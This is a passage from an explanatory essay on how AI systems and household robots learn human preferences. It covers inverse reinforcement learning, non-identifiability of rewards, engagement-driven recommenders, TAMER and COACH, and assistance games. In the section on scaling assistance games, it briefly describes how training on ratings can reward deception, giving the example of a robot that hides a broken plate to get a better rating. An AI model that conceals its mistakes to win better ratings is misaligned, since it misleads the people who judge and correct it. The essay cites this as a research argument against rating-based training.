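The *prior*, $P(R)$, is how plausible a reward function is before observing the person. The *likelihood*, $P(O\mid R)$, comes from the Boltzmann model, so an action is more likely the higher its expected long-run reward under $R$. A designer who expects a few states to matter a great deal and the rest hardly at all can build that into the prior. The method allows for human error and can combine evidence from several people.

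Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their own. It finds the single most probable reward function when the person's policy is optimal and fully known and the prior puts most rewards close to zero. The rule of thumb about rewarding few states is therefore equivalent to a prior. They also proved that a robot unsure about the reward does best on average by optimising the probability-weighted mean of the candidates. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states and slightly imperfect agents, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's.

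### Google Maps

As of August 2026, the largest real-world application of this approach known to Rawat and Rust was a route recommender. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, compared with a few dozen at most in the Pittsburgh model. Rawat and Rust report that the data revealed how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24% worldwide.

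Participation probably couldn't have matched this, because a questionnaire would have had to cover every hill and awkward junction on Earth. But "quality" in this result means agreement with the routes that travellers took, so the experiment shows only that inferred preferences predict travel well. Travellers might still have been happier on other roads. For routes, the gap between what people choose and what would make them happiest is probably small, because people drive the same roads often and soon notice a bad one.

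### Rewards that fit equally well

The main objection to learning preferences from behaviour is that no amount of behaviour uniquely determines them. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the person should do.

A more serious kind appears when the surroundings change. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

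$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')\mid s,a]-h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Whatever the robot gains from $h$ on entering a state, it pays back on leaving, so over a long run the extra terms cancel and the best policy stays the same. That only works while actions keep leading to the same places. Suppose the owner always carries pans round the left side of the table because a chair blocks the right. A reward for going left fits the footage as well as a reward for getting pans onto hooks quickly. Once someone moves the chair, the two rewards recommend different paths.

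Observing people in more environments helps narrow down the rewards that could explain their behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing the same person in two environments that work differently enough identifies the reward up to a constant. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead favours rewards with a simple structure among those that match the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows that the set of possible rewards shrinks as more demonstrators contribute, even if none of them is optimal.

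### A person who picks A four times out of five

More environments don't help if nobody knows how the person's choices relate to what they want. Suppose a person picks A over B 80% of the time. In the choice model, the odds of picking A are $\exp(b\,(V_A-V_B))$. The observed odds are four to one, so

$$b\,(V_A-V_B)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$$

The data determine this product and nothing else.

| Reliability $b$ | Value of A minus value of B | Chance of picking A | Better option for the person |
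|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 80% | A |
| 2 | 0.69 | 80% | A |
| −1 | −1.39 | 80% | B |

After 100 choices, an observer can estimate the 80% figure to within about eight percentage points, and after 10,000, to within one. The extra data make the observer more certain of the 1.39 but don't rule out any of the three explanations.

If the person is equally reliable everywhere, whether $b$ is 1 or 2 is only a matter of units. But suppose the owner hangs up pans 80% of the time when tired, with $b=1$, and puts knives in the block 80% of the time when alert, with $b=2$. The pans then matter twice as much to them as the knives, so a robot with time for only one job should do the pans, even though the footage shows the same percentage for both.

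With $b=-1$, the person reliably errs. A false belief is enough to cause this. An owner who wants the quick wash but has mixed up two buttons on the dishwasher will mostly press the wrong one. A robot can predict which button they will press with 80% accuracy, but if it presses that button for them, they get the slow wash.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work for inferring preferences from behaviour, even though "she likes A" seems simpler than "she likes B and keeps getting it wrong".

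They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Like Christiano in his essay on goal inference, they assume the observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so any remaining error must come from bias.

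Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner turns that reward into that policy. An earlier result by Everitt and colleagues then implies that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

Next they add a preference for simplicity, measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Three peculiar explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

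- The owner wants nothing and just carries out the routine.
- The owner wants to make each movement for its own sake, and always makes the one they want most at that moment.
- The owner hates each of these movements and always picks the one they hate most.

Any compatible pair produces the policy when the planner acts on the reward, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the policy. Each of the peculiar explanations needs only the policy plus a few more lines of code, which puts it within a small constant of the minimum, so the true explanation can be shorter by at most that constant. Even if someone finds the true explanation, negating both its planner and its reward gives another pair, $(-p,-R)$, which describes someone who has the opposite preferences and always fails to satisfy them. This pair produces the same policy and is almost as short.

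The proof is limited to "reasonable" programming languages, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is much more complex than the peculiar ones. They argue that it has to contain facts about human error that the policy alone doesn't supply, such as what counts as a mistake and how far it goes, and that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational. The minus-sign result doesn't depend on this conjecture and is the more serious problem for inferring preferences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post on the result, explains that in physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable. But a robot that has to act on someone's preferences can't treat them and their opposite as interchangeable.

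People can still judge what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, which they call *normative assumptions*. A system can't learn these from observation, so someone has to build them in. The same is true when people participate in the learning, because their corrections and answers are also part of their policy.

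### Assumptions and measurements that narrow the answer

Defenders of learning from behaviour can accept the theorem and still argue that a few modest assumptions help a great deal. Assuming that people choose the better option more often than not makes $b$ positive, which rules out the reversed person in the table. Researchers can also allow for specific errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with particular planning biases, such as overvaluing what comes soonest. A robot using such a model could infer that the owner who throws knives into a drawer at midnight also cares about finding them in the morning.

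Sometimes researchers can safely assume what reward people are pursuing and use their behaviour to infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues, which assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game when they serve. The players' choices of where to serve then revealed what they believed about their chances. But assumptions about rewards can also mislead. Economists often identify rewards by fixing the value of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this value is wrong, the model can match all the past behaviour and still mispredict what people will do after a change.

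Another reply is to measure how reliable people are. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, added a calibration phase in which they gave people a known goal and watched how well they pursued it. In the example above, an observer could ask the person to choose as if A were worth one unit more than B. Someone with $b=1$ would pick A 73% of the time, compared with 88% for $b=2$ and 27% for $b=-1$. A few dozen choices would distinguish the reversed person from the others, provided that people err in the same way when pursuing their own goals. That is also an assumption, since a person who mixes up two buttons at home may read the labels carefully in a laboratory.

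Ghosal and colleagues used four calibration goals with five pieces of feedback each, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more. In simulated grid worlds, fitting $b$ worked much better than assuming $b=1$ when the simulated person was very unreliable. It also helped when errors were systematic, and Ghosal and colleagues report the same benefit in a study with real people. Overestimating reliability did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone slips and picks an option worth one unit less. Under the true reward, that slip has a 27% chance if the robot assumes $b=1$, but less than 1% if it assumes $b=5$, which nearly rules out the true reward. If the person never slips, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones even when the robot assumes a low $b$. However, calibration takes some effort from people, which reduces the advantage of learning from behaviour.

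The remaining reply is to combine sources. Jeon and colleagues' framework, *reward-rational choice*, makes this straightforward, because it treats every kind of feedback as a choice guided by the same reward. If the errors are independent, the robot multiplies the likelihoods:

$$P(R\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i P(c_i\mid R,b_i)$$

Each source of evidence about a person's preferences has its own reliability $b_i$, and combining sources helps when they fail in different ways. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a person prefers A by 1.39 with $b=1$ and that they prefer B by 1.39 with $b=-1$. It asks them to compare the results of A and B, and they choose B. If the robot assumes $b=1$ for the comparison, it becomes 80% confident that they prefer B. But if the comparison is subject to the same reversal as the behaviour, the robot learns nothing from the answer about which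 one they prefer. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best source to ask for also depends on the person, because comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low reliability and less informative at high reliability.

### Clicks and considered wishes

Recommender systems, which choose posts and videos for people, have more behavioural data than almost anything else. They also face the identification problem, because a click may show what someone wants or only what they couldn't resist. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two sets of preferences. Impulsive preferences can keep the user scrolling, while considered preferences depend on whether the time was well spent compared with whatever else the user could have done. The modelled platform wants to make users better off but sees only their engagement.

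A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A user opens an app and finds five good posts, each worth 3 to them on reflection. Reading each post takes time that would otherwise be worth 1, so the five posts bring a net gain of 10. Every later post is worthless, but after each post there is a probability $p$ that the user impulsively reads another. On average, they read $p/(1-p)$ more.

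| What the app offers | Average items read | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 good posts, $p=0.5$ | 6 | 9 |
| 13 good posts, $p=0.5$ | 14 | 25 |
| 5 good posts, $p=0.9$ | 14 | 1 |
| 5 good posts, $p=0.95$ | 24 | −9 |

A platform that raises average session length from 6 to 14 may have made the app much better or much more compulsive, and session length doesn't show which. At $p=0.95$, a user who sees what is happening does best to stop opening the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' full model, too, changes can steadily increase engagement until people abruptly quit. Defenders of behavioural data can partly answer this objection, since quitting is also behaviour and is better evidence of users' considered preferences than another minute of scrolling. But the platform gets that evidence only after spending months learning the wrong thing from engagement.

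Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far clicks and stated wishes diverge. For roughly 800 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023, they compared the tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm put at the top of each timeline with the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated both sets, independently of the platform's own measures. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline.

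Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so the behavioural data carried some information about what they wanted. They did not prefer its political tweets, where the algorithm had learned what people react to rather than what they said they wanted to see. Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Whether that is an improvement depends on what people should want from a timeline, which we can't determine from their clicks or their answers.

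## The case for having people take part during training

The first argument for participation is that recordings of people can't contain the system's own mistakes. Suppose a household robot already handles 97 out of every 100 kitchen situations correctly. Footage of people handling 100 such situations includes about three that could teach it something, and nothing marks which three they are. An owner who watches the robot sees its three mistakes as they happen and can concentrate on correcting those. If the robot improves to 99 out of 100, the same footage is only a third as useful. Each correction is still as useful as before, though the owner has to watch for longer to find each mistake.

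A person who takes part can also express a preference that their past behaviour doesn't show. For example, an owner who has just bought their first cast-iron pan can tell the robot to keep it out of the dishwasher. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that people can teach skills they don't have themselves, such as flying a helicopter.

A person who takes part during training can also see what the robot has learned and where it needs help, while someone who records demonstrations in advance has to guess. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot that can pick up a chair leg but isn't sure where to put it. If the robot shows its teacher two movements that both grasp the leg and then carry it to different places, the teacher can see that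 it has learned to grasp the leg but needs help placing it.

All of this depends on turning a person's reaction into a change in the policy. This is hard because an owner's "no" comes late, doesn't specify what the robot should have done, and may mean something different a week later.

### Predicting the rating

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), treats a rating as a label on what the system has just done. The trainer watches and presses one key for good and another for bad. The system fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the rating for action $a$ in state $s$, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

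$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

Each new rating $h$ adjusts the model in proportion to the error, $h-\hat H(s,a)$. If the trainer gives no rating, the model stays the same, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, but TAMER doesn't add up future ratings, on the assumption that the trainer has already thought ahead. An owner who sees the robot reach for the big pan can work out that it will block the shelf and press "bad" immediately. Adding up ratings can also teach the robot the wrong behaviour. If the owner praises every step towards the drying rack and ignores the steps back, a robot that maximises total praise will pace back and forth in front of the rack. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which treating ratings as rewards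 often produced cycles like this.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris after two practice runs each. Knox and Stone compared the results with those other researchers had published for systems that learned on their own.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
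| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The trainers' feedback replaced a great deal of trial and error, but most of them stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the system play any better. Knox and Stone suggested relying on people early in training and on the game's score later. That works for Tetris, but no score measures whether a kitchen is tidy by its owner's standards, so the trainer's ability to spot faults limits how good the robot can get.

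The original TAMER used simple linear models. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended it to tasks where each state consists of many measurements.

### Which action the person meant

People take at least 0.2 seconds to respond to what they see, and by then a fast system has moved on. Knox and Stone dealt with this by spreading each rating over recent actions, according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one. If $f(x)$ is the probability density of a delay of $x$ seconds, an action that began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it receives a share of

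$$c_i=\int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top. The car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a key press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

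Nineteen people each trained the car. Over its first five attempts, it did better on average than a standard algorithm that Knox and Stone had tuned to do well over twenty attempts. After that, the two performed about equally. With the five worst trainers, the car ended up somewhat behind the algorithm. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the rest, which supports the claim that ordinary users can teach this way.

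Spreading credit over the last second doesn't help when a mistake takes longer to show. If the robot puts a pan away wet on Monday and the owner finds rust on Thursday, pressing "bad" will penalise whatever the robot is doing on Thursday. Comparing recorded clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, avoids the reaction-time problem because the person judges each clip after it ends. However, a clip of one or two seconds wouldn't show the rust either.

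### Ratings that change as the system improves

TAMER assumes that an action in a given situation deserves the same rating whenever it occurs. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green ones. They told each person that their dog started out bad, alright or good at the task. Each dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

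After each step, people moved a slider between punishment and reward, and the researchers scored its position from −50 to 50. For the first step of the third round, the average score was 9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for those that had been alright, and −10.8 for those that had been good. The step was identical, so people must have been judging it against what they had come to expect from the dog.

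MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which interprets a rating as a comparison with the system's current behaviour. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the total reward the system can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be what it can expect if it follows $\pi$ throughout. The difference is the action's *advantage*:

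$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose a wet pan is worth 0 to the owner in the cupboard, 5 on the counter and 10 on the rack.

| Where the robot usually puts wet pans | Advantage of putting one on the counter |
|---|---|
| Cupboard | +5 |
| Counter | 0 |
| Rack | −5 |

An owner who praises the counter in week one and complains about it in week three is therefore being consistent. The zero in the middle row may also explain why trainers give less feedback as training goes on, although tiredness would have the same effect.

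COACH applies the rating directly to the policy. If $\phi$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $\alpha$ for the size of each step and $f$ for the rating, the update is

$$\Delta\phi=\alpha\, f\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a\mid s)$$

Praise makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence has no effect. The real-time version of COACH applies each rating to what the agent was doing a fixed time earlier. The rating also affects the actions before that, with less effect on older ones, so one strong reward can reinforce a long sequence.

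MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH and TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. COACH learned each of five behaviours in under two minutes. TAMER learned three but failed at the two that the trainer had to build from simpler ones. For one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then rewarded the whole journey.

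TAMER also lost behaviour it had learned. The researchers rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, which produced a very high predicted rating. When they later rewarded it only once for staying still, the prediction fell and the robot drove off. In COACH, by contrast, any praise makes an action more likely. However, one of the co-authors did all the training and used the techniques that COACH was designed for, so the comparison may not reflect the results an ordinary owner would get.

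Ordinary owners may also rate different things: the immediate result, whether the action was the one they wanted, or how much better it was than usual. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, and proved that a modified version converges under each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

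Ratings depend on the policy, which is a reason to use them live rather than store them for later. A +5 for the counter is helpful while the robot still uses the cupboard but misleading once it uses the rack.

### Judging what happened or saying what to do next

People can give *evaluative advice*, by rating what the system has just done, or *informative advice*, by telling it what to do next. A person only has to recognise whether an action worked to rate it, but has to know the right action to recommend one. But a recommendation can prevent a mistake and convey more information. If there are eight possible actions, naming the best one conveys $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, while "right" or "wrong" conveys at most 1 bit.

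Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of advice with twenty students with no machine learning experience. They explained the best strategy for Mountain Car to everyone. Ten students then approved or disapproved of the car's last action, and ten told it to go left or right next. Everyone initially had half a second per step to respond, and could stop whenever they liked.

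The students who recommended actions were almost twice as accurate as those who rated them. They also gave advice on more than twice as many steps, and on almost twice as large a share of the steps available. Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay explains much of the difference in accuracy. The right direction in Mountain Car rarely changes from one step to the next, so "left" is usually still correct if it arrives a step late. A late "no" is more likely to be wrong, because an untrained car acts almost at random and has probably switched to a different action. If so, the students may have judged well but too slowly, and people would give more accurate ratings to a kitchen robot that took ten seconds over each pan.

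Bignold and colleagues counted p-values up to 0.1146 as significant because the sample was small, and this cutoff is exactly the p-value of the weakest result they call significant. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and in the number of steps are still significant, but the difference in the share of steps (p = 0.11) isn't.

Students gave positive ratings to actions 66% of the time, with individual shares ranging from 57% to 100%. TAMER can cope with such generous trainers as long as they rate better actions higher, because it simply chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. A system that maximized the total of its ratings could learn to take the longest route, because every extra step would tend to earn more praise.

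This experiment supports asking for recommendations when the person knows the answer, as these students did. It didn't aim to measure how well the cars learned. For tasks like flying the helicopter, most people may only be able to give ratings, because they can recognise good flying but couldn't say which way to move the controls.

### When a system should ask

In the methods so far, the trainer decides when to speak. A system can also decide for itself when it needs help, and the theory for this comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In their game, which later researchers call an *assistance game*, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward function $r$. Together they try to maximise

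$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t)\right]$$

where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the robot's actions. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these as the person acts. Since its payoff is whatever the person values, it benefits from finding out what that is. As the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person who acts as if they were alone is suboptimal in this game, and that the best solution may involve active teaching by the person and active learning by the robot. Their example of the paperclips and staples is a simple case.

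The inverse reinforcement learning methods used for taxi routes first estimate a reward function and then act on it. In an assistance game, the robot learns and acts in a single process. Rohin Shah and colleagues make the case for this approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). De Peuter and Kaski follow them in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), arguing that such a system can reduce its uncertainty where it matters for the decisions it faces.

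A small example shows how this works. Suppose a robot has to guess which of two things its owner wants. A correct guess is worth 10, a wrong one costs 10, and the robot can ask first at a cost of 1. If it is correct with probability $p$, guessing is worth

$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$$

and asking is worth $10-1=9$.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
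| 60% | 2 | 9 | Ask |
| 80% | 6 | 9 | Ask |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | Either |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9 | Act |

So the robot should act without asking only when it is more than 95% confident. The threshold would be lower if a wrong guess were easy to undo.

The same arithmetic shows why it helps to wait to ask until the answer matters. Say the kitchen has 50 objects, the robot is 60% sure where each one goes, and only three need putting away tonight. Guessing all three is worth 6. Asking about all 50 beforehand subtracts 50 and earns 30, for a net loss of 20. Asking about the three as they come up is worth 27. The gap shrinks if the robot works in the same kitchen for years and every object eventually comes up, so asking as objects come up is most useful in new or changing situations.

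A robot that expects to learn more can also put off steps that it can't reverse, whereas one that has finished learning has no future answer to wait for. Suppose the owner is out until ten and the robot can't tell whether a jar of grey paste is rubbish or sourdough starter. If it is still learning, it can do the washing-up and leave the jar until the owner gets back.

These benefits depend on the robot's confidence matching its accuracy. A robot that is 97% confident but right only 60% of the time will expect 9.4 from acting but get 2 on average, and it will never ask the question that would have helped. The person's answers also have to be reliable. If the owner answers correctly only 90% of the time, asking is worth 7, and the robot should act without asking once it is more than 85% confident.

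A robot that asks for a demonstration whenever it is unsure makes people jump between unrelated situations, which is tiring and leads to mistakes. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) had a simulated robot arm ask for demonstrations from easy to hard instead. For example, when learning to push a cube around an obstacle, it started close to the goal and moved further back as it improved. On four tasks, this produced higher final success rates than three other ways of learning from demonstrations. In a study with 26 people, this approach also took less of the demonstrators' time and led to fewer failed attempts than another method in which the robot asks for help. The demonstrators also taught better afterwards, even on tasks they hadn't seen.

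### Solving larger assistance games

The main obstacle to using assistance games has been computation. The original method considers every possible plan for the person, where a plan specifies what the person would do under each possible reward function. With two actions and 20 possible reward functions, there are $2^{20}$ such plans, or more than a million, for a single step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by exploiting the person's knowledge of the reward. They could then solve larger games, in which the simulated person taught the robot and the robot did better when it interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

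Even so, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues observe in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. More complex settings require an accurate model of how people behave and good decisions under uncertainty, and their paper presents a method meant to scale to them. They see assistance games as an alternative to training assistants on human ratings, partly because ratings can reward deception. A robot that hides a broken plate may get a better rating from its owner, but in an assistance game its payoff depends on what the owner actually wants, and the owner doesn't want broken plates hidden.

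*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat many times. It measures *assistance regret*, how much less the pair earned than they would have with the best pair of policies in hindsight. Such guarantees apply to the game as the designer has written it down, and don't show that a neural network trained in one kitchen will detect when it is uncertain in another.

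### When people aren't teaching

A robot that expects to be taught can read too much into what people do. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and has to infer, by watching someone walk, whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking uses it half the time, while a person who is teaching always uses it, to show that it's allowed. If the grass isn't allowed, both use the pavement.

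Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes an ordinary walker, the chance that the grass is allowed falls to one third:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1}=\frac13$$

If the robot assumes the person is teaching, the chance falls to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass. A robot that mistakes a teacher for someone just walking draws a conclusion that is too cautious but in the right direction, while a robot that makes the opposite mistake may be certain of something false.

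Milli and Dragan prove that in every game where a person and a robot share a payoff, each pairing in the table earns at least as much as the one below it. One robot plays the best response to an ordinary person. The teacher is someone who teaches that robot, and a second robot plays the best response to the teacher.

| Person | Robot expects | Why the pair earns at least as much as the next one |
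|---|---|---|
| Teacher | A teacher | This robot is the best response to a teacher |
| Teacher | An ordinary person | By definition, a teacher does at least as well with this robot as an ordinary person does |
| Ordinary person | An ordinary person | This robot is the best response to an ordinary person |
| Ordinary person | A teacher | (lowest) |

If the robot might be wrong about the person, it is therefore safer to assume that they aren't teaching.

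Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, and the robot had to infer which. Half the instructions told people that a learner would see their demonstration. The robot that expected teaching did worse than the other robot with ordinary demonstrations, as the theory predicts. It also did slightly worse when people were trying to teach, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. People probably vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person made no difference. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better, because people can learn how to teach them.

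This weakens the argument for assuming that teachers are skilled, but not the argument for having people present, because a robot can still learn from a correction that it interprets literally.

People may also not yet know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a robot that helps a person choose among options whose value the person is still discovering, like a gambler trying slot machines. An owner who tries the drying rack once and goes back to a tea towel may have been experimenting. If so, a robot that treats both choices as settled preferences will misjudge what the owner wants.

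De Peuter and Kaski's assistant suggests actions and leaves the decisions to the person. If the person rejects a good suggestion, the assistant allows for the possibility that they want something else and the possibility that they have misunderstood the problem. Earlier assistance methods could account for such biases only if the designer knew them in advance. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, the assistant led to better results than systems that learned a reward and then made the decisions themselves. Letting the assistant act as well as advise improved results further, but gave up some of the safety that comes from the person being able to reject its suggestions. The designers had specified the kinds of bias that the simulated people had, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to anyone who does not specify them.

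### Helping without inferring a reward

Another response is to stop trying to work out what the person wants. Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), train an assistant to increase the person's influence over what happens next, which they call *empowerment*. They measure it by the mutual information between the person's action now and the state $s^+$ at some later time:

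$$I(a^H;\,s^+\mid s)$$

Suppose a person is equally likely to try to go left or right, but a box blocks the left, so they end up in the same place either way. Their action then carries 0 bits of information about where they will be. If the assistant moves the box, the two actions lead to different places, so their action carries 1 bit. The assistant has helped without knowing which way the person wanted to go.

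Myers and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook that imitated human play. The table shows the average rewards in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

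In the cramped room, the assistant that inferred a reward did much worse than one that moved at random, so acting on a wrong guess about what someone wants can be worse than not guessing. However, this result comes from one inference method in one game, and no real people took part.

Myers and colleagues also prove that for a long enough time horizon, a person's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of their empowerment. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, but real people often have narrower goals, some of which involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. Similarly, an owner may want the biscuits on the top shelf in order to eat fewer of them. An assistant that maximises the owner's options would leave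 the biscuits within reach until the owner had a way to tell it otherwise.

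## Why inferred preferences lag behind intent

An owner who took up baking in March and now wants the big board left out can tell the robot, or wait for it to infer the change from their behaviour. People who favour learning from behaviour will say that a robot with a better model of how people change would detect this soon enough, while those who favour participation will say that it often won't until somebody corrects it.

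Who is right depends on whether the gap is lag or bias, and if it is lag, how long the owner would have to wait.

### Old evidence that outweighs new

Suppose the owner has two places for the board, A and B, and picks the one they want 80% of the time. The robot keeps track of the log-odds that the owner wants A:

$$L=\ln\frac{P(\text{wants A})}{P(\text{wants B})}$$

$L$ rises by $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ each time the owner picks A and falls by the same amount each time they pick B. While they want A, the average change per choice is $0.8\times1.39-0.2\times1.39=0.83$. After 20 choices $L$ is about 16.6, which means odds of roughly 17 million to one in favour of A.

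After the owner changes their mind, each new choice lowers $L$ by 0.83 on average, so the robot needs about 20 new choices to cancel 20 old ones, and 100 to cancel 100. The delay in detecting a change therefore grows with the number of earlier choices. The robot calculates correctly, but it assumes that the owner has always wanted the same thing, so it treats 20 choices each way as a tie.

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the best rule for an observer who knows that the source of the evidence may switch. They were studying human perception, but the rule works for any two alternatives. Let $H$ be the probability of a change between one choice and the next. If the robot gives probability $p$ to the owner having wanted A last time, then before seeing the next choice it should give A the probability

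$$p'=(1-H)\,p+H\,(1-p)$$

However sure the robot was, $p'$ can't exceed $1-H$, so the log-odds before each new choice can't exceed $\ln\frac{1-H}{H}$. With a 5% chance of change ($H = 0.05$), the limit is about 2.9, whether the robot has seen 20 choices or 2,000.

| Chance of change the robot assumes | Ceiling on the log-odds | New choices needed to favour B | Slips in a row that would fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
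| 0 | None | About 20 after 20 old choices, 100 after 100 | 13 after 20 old choices |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | About 8 | 5 |
| 5% | 2.9 | About 3, and a fourth to be fairly sure | 2 |

The last column shows that robots that adapt faster to a change of mind also switch wrongly more often. An owner who still wants A and slips 20% of the time will slip twice in a row about once every 30 choices, which is enough to make the robot in the bottom row switch. If the owner puts the board away once a day and changes their mind once a year, that robot will catch the one real change quickly but switch wrongly about once a month.

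Every observer faces some version of this trade-off. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the statistics, gives the shortest average delay that any method can achieve if it may announce a change too early with probability $\alpha$. For small $\alpha$,

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{|\ln\alpha|}{D+|\ln(1-\rho)|}$$

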